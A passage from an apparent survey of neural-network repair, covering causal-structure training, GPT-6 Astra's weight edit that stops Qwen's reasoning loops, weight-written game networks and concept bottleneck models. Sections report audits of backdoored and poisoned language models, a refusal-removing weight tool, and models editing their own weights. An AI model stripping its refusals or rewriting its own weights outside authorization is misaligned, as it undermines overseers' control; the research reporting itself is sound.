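The training loss, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives it, is

L = L_task + λ L_IIT

L_task is the usual error on the task, L_IIT is the average disagreement after such swaps, and λ sets how much the swaps count. If the disagreement falls to zero for all pairs of inputs, the network has the program's causal structure, at least for the variables the developer matched. The developer chooses which part of the network holds which variable, and different choices can give different results, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) points out.

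Even when the network and program agree, the network might do part of the work in places that correspond to nothing in the program. The strict version of the method therefore also swaps activations in those places and penalizes any change in the output. *InterpBench* (2024) used it to train 85 transformers from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. All 86 networks agreed with their programs after every tested swap of a matched part, and their outputs didn't change after any tested swap elsewhere. For numerical outputs, a change of less than 0.05 counted as no change. The tests used randomly sampled validation inputs, so rare flaws might remain on unusual inputs.

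To repair a network, a developer would edit the program and continue training the network, using targets from the edited version. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this controls how the network reaches the new answer. But it requires a program that describes the old network well enough to edit. The InterpBench networks don't have this problem because their developers started with the programs.

### Repairs so far

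The most detailed evidence on repair comes from the networks that convert to Python. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained them on nine tasks and searched for inputs that made them fail. One program, which counts how often each token occurs, was right on every test example but wrong on seven copies of the token 4. Its code showed that it counted the seven copies correctly, but its last step could only choose among the answers one to six, because seven was never the answer in a training example.

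Lee and colleagues added training examples with counts of six and seven and retrained the whole network instead of editing the code. One network of this design had failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, but all five retrained networks answered every input correctly. Adding the missing answer by hand would probably not have been enough, since 36 of the 42 failures involved a count of six, which the network could already output.

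The same approach did badly on sorting. Five networks averaged 11 errors on the 19,530 possible inputs, including some on the five lists that repeat one number six times. Training on more lists with many repeats fixed all five of those lists in every network, but the average number of errors rose to 48, which testing only the targeted lists would have missed. Other mixtures of examples raised the average as high as 230. Only one of about 30 retrained networks made no errors.

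The programs for ranking tokens by frequency have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues traced one wrong answer to the final step, which weighted a correct count badly. After retraining with more data, the network made a similar error on the same input, but a different count pushed it toward a different wrong answer. The researchers could explain single errors but couldn't recover the full algorithm, so nobody could say which line to change.

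There is almost no evidence on the full cycle of decompiling, editing and writing back for transformers trained in the ordinary way. The closest case, which Lindner and colleagues cite, is an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer that does modular addition. They replaced some of its components with idealized versions, which could improve its performance. Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting Tracr to make such replacements more generally, by compiling one part of a model at a time.

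That is probably the most realistic use of compilation for language models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a short RASP program, but it may contain such programs for particular tasks. A known candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Their method recovered the same mechanism from a small network trained to copy lists.

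## Language models that repair other networks by writing weights

Nobody has decompiled a whole language model, but a patch requires only a description of the flaw. In November 2026, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that GPT-6 Astra could find such descriptions and write the patches. They gave Astra several networks to explain or repair and asked it to write others from scratch, all without gradient training. They call this weight-space programming, and they predict that language models will soon optimize weights by reasoning about them. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with about 800 million weights, drew the most attention.

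### Removing loops from a small language model

Qwen3.5-0.8B has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches the token limit, and its developers warn users about this. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at math. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) points out that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not say how to fix it. Astra could inspect the model's weights with Python and run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems or texts.

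*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) works through the repair using the logs the MIT team released. Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each made up of a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that went in circles. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The loop direction u is the average over the looping texts minus the average over the productive ones, scaled to length 1.

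Next, Astra looked for weights that write u into the residual stream. Each MLP in this model ends with a matrix W, which turns 3,584 hidden activations into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds it to the stream x:

new x = x + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

Here w_j is column j of W, and h_j is the activation that decides how much of that column to add. The number u·w_j measures how far column j points along the loop direction. The edit subtracts a multiple α of that part:

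new w_j = w_j − α(u·w_j)u

Suppose u·w_j is 0.2 and the activation h_j is 3, so the column adds 0.6 along the loop direction u. With α = 1, the edited column adds nothing along u. With α = 6, its component along u becomes 0.2 − 1.2 = −1, so it adds −3 and pushes the model away from looping. Neither edit changes what the column adds in other directions.

Astra chose α and the columns by trial and error, on layers 15 and 19.

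| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | about 9% |
| all 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| all 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| all 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

When Astra used a random direction instead of u, accuracy reached only 12.5%, which suggests the gain came from u and not from disturbing the two layers. Each trial used a new batch of problems, so smaller differences between rows could be due to chance.

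The last row shows the final edit, which changes only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector, so the change to each matrix is a rank-one edit, the product of one column vector and one row vector:

ΔW = u vᵀ, with v_j = −α(u·w_j) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest

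At each token, the edit adds (v·h)u to the residual stream. This addition grows with the activity of the edited units and is zero when they are inactive. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration of the repair, shows that the addition is about two to four times larger inside loops than elsewhere in the same answer. This comparison is based on only four recorded loops, but it would help explain how such a strong edit could leave ordinary reasoning mostly intact.

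The readable form here is very small, consisting of one direction, labeled "looping", and a number for each column measuring how much of that direction the column writes. The label is less secure at α = 6, which adds a large push away from looping, than at α = 1, which only removes the push toward it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A direction's effect at one strength may therefore be a poor guide to its effect at another, so the case for α = 6 depends on the trials.

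### What the scores measure

The edited model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It also improved on IFEval, a test of following instructions, although Astra was trained only on math. The same loops may have been spoiling both kinds of answer.

Astra had made separate attempts with smaller budgets. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (Novaknown, 2026) report the scores for all three.

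| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | Answers that hit the token limit | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 93.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 87.2% | 49.0% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 86.4% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 62.3% |

Math accuracy rose sharply only when the model stopped looping. Between the first row and the last, the share of answers that finished rose by 60 percentage points and accuracy by 40, so about two in three of the additional finished answers were correct. Takehi and colleagues say that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. When they tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

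Maier's main reservation is that there was only one run per budget. On IFEval, 25 passes did worse than 10, so luck may have mattered as much as the budget. The evidence for the edit itself is stronger, because Barry reran it and got 50.9% on MATH-500, compared with 7.0% without it. But nobody knows how often Astra would find an edit this good if it started again.

A second criticism concerns the baseline. Qwen's developers ship the model with thinking off. Novaknown reports that a user ran the unedited model that way, with the same token limit, and it scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the answers were counted. Only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit. Someone who wanted better math scores could have turned thinking off instead of editing the weights.

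Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off raises the score but doesn't fix the weights. That seems partly fair, since the loops are a real flaw in a mode that people use, and the edit removed about two-thirds of them. But the sixfold gain mostly reflects how much of the model's existing ability the loops had hidden, so it isn't a good guide to what editing weights usually achieves.

Thinking-off mode also tests locality, since the model had almost no loops there to repair. Jonathan Coletti, whose replication Novaknown describes, found that the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the original on MATH-500 in this mode, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.3 to −0.1. It scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 lower on IFEval. These losses are small next to a gain of 40 points, but thinking is off by default, so anyone who runs the edited model without changing that setting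 gets only the losses.

### The same repair by linear program

The patch is tiny, but producing it took a lot of work. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the successful attempt took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage. According to Barry, Astra found u in 15 minutes and then spent about 8 hours choosing v, which determines which columns change and by how much.

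Barry noticed that choosing v is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which one minimizes a sum subject to linear inequalities. The push at token t is v·h_t, where h_t holds the hidden activations at that token. Barry labeled some tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping and others, from well before any loop began, as productive. The program is then:

- minimize the sum of |v_j| over all columns
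- such that v·h_t ≤ −δ at every looping token
- and |v·h_t| ≤ ε at every productive token

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, as a proxy for efficacy. The second keeps the push on ordinary reasoning below ε, which enforces a form of locality. In practice, no v meets every condition, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set most of the v_j to exactly zero, so the program selects the columns as well as the amounts. Barry then kept the eight most important columns in each layer and solved again for those alone.

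| Edit | Changed weights | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with a u found by script | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's direction, the program matched Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights, and each solution took about a minute on a graphics processor. For the last row, a simple repetition detector labeled Qwen's answers, and the direction was the difference between the averages. This method used no language model and did nearly as well. Astra's hand-written texts may have been slightly better material than Qwen's real output, and the UC San Diego group also found that short synthetic texts work better. All of Barry's edits used the two layers that Astra had picked, so the comparison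 doesn't test that choice.

Barry also found that a steering vector achieves the same repair, which isn't surprising because the edit in the formula only adds some amount of u. The UC San Diego group shows that the edit is a special case of steering in which the strength depends linearly on the current activations. They improved the repair further by training the vector that sets this strength while keeping the direction fixed. Writing the edit into the weights still has a practical advantage, because the repaired model runs in ordinary software with no extra step.

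Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same. The method closely resembles Heretic, an open-source tool that finds the direction behind a model's refusals and edits the weights so that they write less of it, so writing the edit back into the weights was already routine. Astra's contribution was to run the whole investigation, from the first looping answers to a tested patch, with little guidance beyond the hint about loops.

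### A car controller repaired in one reply

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the MIT experiments don't share a single technique. In the Qwen repair, Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model many times. The only networks where Astra worked from raw numbers alone had 17,000 to 172,000 weights.

The largest of these controlled a simulated car that has to back up before it can jump a ramp. Researchers had trained the network with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method of learning from rewards. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that after about a billion training steps the car still drove straight at the slope and got stuck. It failed in all 256 test episodes.

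Astra received the network's weights as text, along with a description of the scene, a description of the network's inputs and outputs, and a record of one failure. It had no tools and changed about 6,000 weights (3.5%) in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

This is better evidence that a language model can work directly with trained weights than the Qwen repair is. Maier considers the measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit. The task also suits the method, because an observer could state the missing behavior, "back up first", in a sentence.

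### Writing a network from a plan

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write game-playing networks from scratch. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this experiment in three days. For the game Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, compared with 517 in the MIT experiment. To rule out the possibility that Astra had memorized the weights, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These networks averaged 515 on the versions they were written for, where the network for the standard game scored almost nothing.

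The written networks work much like those Tracr compiles. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT team's Breakout network are nonzero. The first layer computes where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. Many of the weights are so large that the units act as on/off switches. This is why Goworek and colleagues could turn the network into Python code that matched it in every state they tested. Two language models each wrote such code within about six minutes, without running the network. The models found that two units track the ball's direction, four predict its landing column, and the network does not use the bricks.

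The same two models also decompiled weaker networks, including one that scored only 1, into programs that reproduced the networks' flaws exactly. For networks like these, it looks feasible to read the program, correct the faulty line and write the weights again. But a network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, which have a typical size of 0.08, so the exact match is weak evidence about networks of that kind.

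Writing weights also fails when there is no good plan to start from. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and the networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same shape gives 97%. A person who tried to write down rules for recognizing a 9 would probably do badly too. Earlier language models show the same dependence on plans, since they could write good Breakout strategies in Python about one generation before they could write them as weights.

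### Auditing a network without running it

A repair starts with finding the flaw, and reading weights is much less reliable for this than the game results might suggest. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the MIT team's four trained networks, it correctly named the game in every run. But Goedecke points out that the networks' inputs carry labels such as "agent" and correspond to cells of a grid. A few lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap on which a person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

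A single success can be misleading. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller open model to name three of the four games. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right a little under 40% of the time over 33 runs per game.

They also trained networks on games that Astra had not seen in this form. In one, an agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine mole holes and named the game, but it incorrectly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. A repair would usually need to change what the actions do, which is the part Astra got wrong.

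The audits of language models had a similar result. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two models or two adapters (small add-ons made by fine-tuning) as text and asked it to identify the harmful one without running any code.

| Harmful network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Language model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Language model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
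| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so it would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six, and at least 23 of 32 about one time in a hundred. Only the first and third rows are therefore good evidence of skill. The two backdoor figures come from two settings of Astra's reasoning effort, and neither differs from chance.

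The poisoned language models produced gibberish whenever a trigger keyword appeared. Astra never identified the trigger or described this behavior. In the model poisoned throughout training, Astra found a few rare tokens with unusual weights and mistook them for the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish. For the model poisoned at the end of training, Astra wrongly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early.

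An auditor could use such a result to reject a suspicious model, but not to repair it, because a patch needs a description of the behavior to remove. Whether Astra can identify the behavior seems to depend on whether it can run the network. In an MIT test reported by Maier, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. It succeeded on all three pairs it was given once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, though guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Liu and Yang's result is consistent with this, since Astra could calculate the network's predictions when it found the flaw they had planted.

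### What a readable plan adds

The loop repair would be hard to judge from its 131,072 new weight values alone. Astra also supplied its plan, which was to find the direction and then reverse it in the columns that write it, so other people could rebuild the edit with fewer weights and compare it with steering. The plan also implies, as the values alone would not, that the edit should do little for a model that rarely loops, which is what happened with Gemma.

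A study of rounding errors shows why a plan is useful and what is needed to get one. In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) trained an image classifier with about 20,000 weights to an accuracy of 81.4%. Urban then quantized it, rounding every weight to the nearest of 15 levels so that each could be stored in fewer bits, and accuracy fell to 60.4%. Urban gave Claude Opus 5.5 both versions as text, with no tools, and told it that accuracy had fallen.

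Opus reasoned that neighboring pixels in natural images are usually similar, so the output of a 3 × 3 filter depends mainly on the sum of its nine weights. If the nine rounding errors add up to 1.3 steps, rounding one weight the other way reduces the total to 0.3 steps. Opus worked through all 2,200 filters by hand, changing 1,364 weights and raising accuracy to 77.95%. A script that applies the same rule takes milliseconds and reaches 77.8%.

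The rule was already in the research literature, and once it is stated, there is no reason to have a language model do the arithmetic. Knowing to look for it was harder. When Urban gave Opus only the original weights and asked for a 4-bit version, without mentioning any loss of accuracy, Opus mostly rounded the weights to the nearest level and scored 60.6%. In both this study and the Qwen repair, a person had already pointed out the problem.

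In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let open Qwen models edit themselves and gave them a helper function that applies the same formula as the loop repair. The model with 27 billion weights measured its own internal activity, edited where it found a difference and compared its answers with and without the edit. In five of its first eight sessions under the stricter protocol, it withdrew the edit or made none. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model with 9 billion weights changed itself more or less at random and submitted an edit that had failed its own tests, which cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Smaller models are worse at most things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a diagnosis, but it does show that an unguided edit can destroy a model's accuracy.

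The 27-billion-weight model also repaired a damaged copy of itself, in which Fan and colleagues had replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise about 200 times the normal size. The damaged copy solved almost nothing. The repair was developed on written math problems but generalized to image tasks, where it brought the copy back to 83% of the original accuracy. But values that large are easy to spot, unlike a learned behavior such as a backdoor.

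Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a model in which a program designed by a language model fills 97% of the stored weights with tables of word statistics. Kim found that writing new facts into these tables failed, because the last few words before an answer are nearly always the same question template. Kim instead keeps the edits out of the weights, in a separate layer of records that a person can read or delete. Each record holds a subject, an answer and the model's internal state at the point where it should give that answer. The layer raises the answer's score only if the subject appears word for word in the recent text and the model's current state closely matches the stored one.

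After 10,000 additions, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and its answers to 98.2% of unrelated questions stayed the same. Models edited with fine-tuning or LoRA recalled at most 36.3% of the edits and became much worse at predicting text in general. The records work well partly because nothing has to translate them into weights. For the same reason, they can't change how the network reasons. They also can't represent a loop like Qwen's, because it has no subject or answer to store.

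## Correcting a model through named concepts

Kim's records let a person delete a fact but not a step of reasoning. To edit a step, a person needs a readable form that shows it under a familiar name. Concept bottleneck models have such a form built in. They first use the input to predict named concepts, such as the color of a bird's wings, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Early versions were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, closed most of the gap by building the models from modern networks.

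### From input to concepts to label

Let x be the input, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted label. The model has two parts, a concept predictor p and a label predictor q:

ĉ = p(x), ŷ = q(ĉ)

To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The training data therefore need concept labels as well as answers. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and 11,788 bird photos with 112 concepts. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

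- **Independent:** p learns to predict the true concepts, and q separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** p learns in the same way, and q then learns from p's predictions.
- **Joint:** p and q learn together by minimizing (label error) + λ × (concept error).

| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
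| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors on a four-level scale of arthritis severity. The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds. Joint training recovered much of that loss because it lets the concepts shift slightly to improve label prediction.

### One prediction or the whole model

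If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can set that concept to its true value, and q then recomputes the grade. In Koh and colleagues' simulations, correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, because the model's concepts were too far from their labels.

This kind of correction is a form of steering, so the model can make the same mistake on the next patient. A permanent repair has to change q. If q is linear, the score for a label is

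score = w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + b

and each weight shows how much one concept counts toward that label. Setting a weight to zero changes every later prediction. As with the curves of the pneumonia model, the edit involves no writing error. The concept predictor p, however, is still an ordinary network that nobody has read.

### Fitting concepts to a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the concepts after training. They start from e(x), the vector that a finished network computes just before its last layer:

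1. For each concept, such as stripes, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that don't.
2. They fit a flat boundary between the two groups of vectors. The concept's direction v is the vector at right angles to this boundary.
3. They score every image on each concept as s = e(x)·v / ‖v‖².
4. They train a linear layer with few nonzero weights to predict the label from these scores.

The images in the first step can come from outside the network's training data. With CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space, one can skip the first two steps and use the vector for the word "stripes".

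The result is a replacement for the network's last layer, and it has a reading error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. On skin lesions, eight medical concepts did nearly as well as the original network. (The score, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of lesions by risk, went from 0.963 to 0.947.)

To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid version with a side path r, a second linear layer that reads e(x) directly:

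score = w·s + b + r(e(x))

They train r last, with the concept weights frozen, so that it learns what the concepts don't capture. This brought CIFAR-100 accuracy back to 68.0%. The hybrid works much like a patch, since editing w doesn't change what r has learned.

### Pruning "dog" from a table classifier

Suppose every table in the training photos appears with a dog. For the label "table", the linear layer weights a flat top at 1.2, wood at 0.8 and a dog at 2.0. An editor prunes the dog concept by setting its weight to zero.

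Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried rescaling the weights that remain, so that the label's weights keep their original total size. For positive weights, the factor is

1 + (sum of pruned weights) / (sum of remaining weights) = 1 + 2.0/2.0 = 2

The table below gives made-up concept scores for three photos. The model answers "table" when that label scores higher than any other.

| Photo | Flat top | Wood | Dog | Best other label | Table score, original | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
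|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table without a dog | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Motorcycle with a dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stove in a wooden kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Pruning corrects the model's prediction for the motorcycle photo, which it had classified as a table. It doesn't correct the prediction for the photo of a table without a dog, because the dog concept contributed almost nothing to that photo's score. Rescaling corrects that prediction, but it also makes the model classify the stove as a table.

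### Experiments on shifted photos

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both edits in ten scenarios built from MetaShift, a collection that groups photos of each object by what else appears in them. In one scenario, the training photos of tables also show dogs, while the test photos of tables show cats. The editor knew which concept was spurious and did not need new photos. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on photos from the test setting.

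| Edit | Concepts only | With side path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Prune | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Prune and rescale | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tune | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Pruning alone helped little, as the example suggests. In the concepts-only version, it lowered accuracy in three of the ten scenarios, though only by an image or two each time. Pruning with rescaling achieved nearly half the gain that fine-tuning did.

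These accuracies appear to cover only the class whose photos had shifted. If so, they don't count errors like the stove, where a higher "table" score makes the model label images from another class as "table".

### Thirty people choose what to prune

The user study reports accuracy for all classes. Thirty volunteers, mostly machine-learning practitioners and researchers, each edited models in nine new scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for one class and picked the ones to remove. Nobody told them what the spurious concept was or how accurate the model was. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

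The table shows the concepts-only version. The right-hand column averages the results that Yuksekgonul and colleagues list for each scenario.

| Edit | Shifted class | All five classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| Pruning by users | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Greedy pruning, using test photos | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuning, using test photos | 82.4% | 79.9% |

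All 30 users improved the average accuracy on the shifted class, though only eight improved it in every scenario. Their edits achieved about half of fine-tuning's gain on that class and over 80% of the gain from a program that tried out deletions on the test photos.

The right-hand column is more favorable to pruning. A gain of 9.9 points in one of five equal classes should raise overall accuracy by about 2 points, and it rose by 1.9, so the users' edits hardly affected accuracy on the other classes. Fine-tuning gained 20.4 points on the shifted class, but overall accuracy fell slightly, so the other four classes lost between 5 and 6 points each on average. Fine-tuning with more photos of those classes might have avoided this. Still, users with no data achieved higher overall accuracy than fine-tuning did, and they spent only half a minute per model.

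### Estimating a retrained model

Fine-tuning was the only kind of retraining in this comparison. Nobody trained a model from the start without the pruned concept. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) derives formulas that estimate what such training would produce, and *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same derivation. Both rely on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's weights would change if one part of the training loss were different. In its basic form, the estimate after removing a concept is

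new θ ≈ θ + H⁻¹∇L

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the removed concept's share of the loss, and H holds the second derivatives of the loss that remains. For the label predictor, the method sets the concept to zero in all the training data, estimates the new weights and then deletes the unused input.

Unlike pruning, this adjusts the other weights to make up for the missing concept. That should help if the concept was badly labeled or a developer no longer has the right to use it. It is less suitable for a spurious concept, because a model trained on the same photos without "dog" would probably give more weight to "leash" or "sofa", and a good estimate of that model would do the same.

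### Concept scores that carry other information

Pruning removes a concept's influence only if that influence runs through the concept's own score. Most models use soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and the exact value can carry information about things other than the concept. Researchers call this leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, but the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

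If a dog in the photo also raises the table classifier's wood score by 0.5, then before the edit a dog adds 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 to the table score. After pruning, it still adds 0.4 through the wood score. Rescaling doubles that to 0.8, a third of the original influence, even though the list of weights no longer includes dogs.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured leakage by training X-ray models with a single concept each. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the X-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. They could outperform the predictor given the true value only by passing extra information through the concept's score. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer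 to that predictor's.

Separate training isn't a complete solution, however. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images included no fours or fives, so the true answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. It was right 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The scores depend on how much each image resembles a 4 or a 5, so they contain some information about which digit it is.

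Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether an extra, unlabeled unit would collect the leaked information. They made data in which three independent concepts determine the label, and left one concept out of training. The extra unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the other two, so an editor could not count on finding everything unnamed there.

A model with a low leakage score isn't necessarily editable either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures and found that one had almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

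### Yes-or-no concepts and side paths

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no, which gives a "hard" bottleneck. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were uninformative about the label. Accuracy fell from a high level to about 50%, as it should when the concepts can't help predict the label.

On realistic data, rounding can also remove useful information. A hard model that predicts each concept separately can't represent that an animal has either fur or scales but not both. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, so each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. In their results on birds, they count the predicted concepts as correct only if all 112 are right.

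| Bottleneck | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, separate concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second row is the clearest sign of leakage, since the model almost never got all the concepts right but still named the species correctly in four cases out of five. Correcting concepts made soft joint models worse and both kinds of hard model better. The last model seems clearly preferable for an editor, although it is one percentage point less accurate and trains more slowly. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts, if there are enough of them, can carry unintended information about the images.

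Rounding doesn't help when the list of concepts is incomplete. Developers then often add a side path from the input to the label, as in the hybrid models. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a path might also use the concept that a user is trying to change. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give this explanation for the smaller gain from pruning the hybrid models in the MetaShift scenarios. In their user study, however, pruning helped both versions almost equally, by 9.4 points with the side path and 9.9 without it. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the volunteers in the user study usually removed several concepts and the models there used CLIP's concepts.

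Havasi and colleagues restricted the side path to a set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts. Correcting the named concepts then worked about as well as in a model trained on the complete list of concepts. Their design also lets a developer average over the side path and predict from the named concepts alone. The difference in accuracy between these predictions and the full model's shows how much the model depends on information outside the named concepts.

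*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that can't use "scales" because nobody labeled it will be bad at recognizing reptiles. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when users correct its concepts. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to predict well when every concept is set to its true value.

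In practice, users correct only a few concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that these partial corrections can make predictions worse. Suppose the concept predictor often misses bone spurs in older patients, and the side path has learned to raise the grade to compensate. If a doctor marks the spur as present, it raises the grade a second time. Verghese and colleagues prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage. Their training penalty for corrections that increase the error substantially reduced the harm without loss of accuracy.

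These remedies are meant for corrections, and permanently deleting a concept requires more. A side path that detects dogs might be harmless when a user corrects a photo's other concepts, but it would still undo much of the effect of pruning "dog".

### Training an ordinary network to respond to concepts

Correcting a concept in a network without a bottleneck may have no effect, because the later layers may not use it. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the missing connection into the weights. They first train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations z at one layer. When a user supplies corrected concepts c′, they look for new activations z′ that minimize

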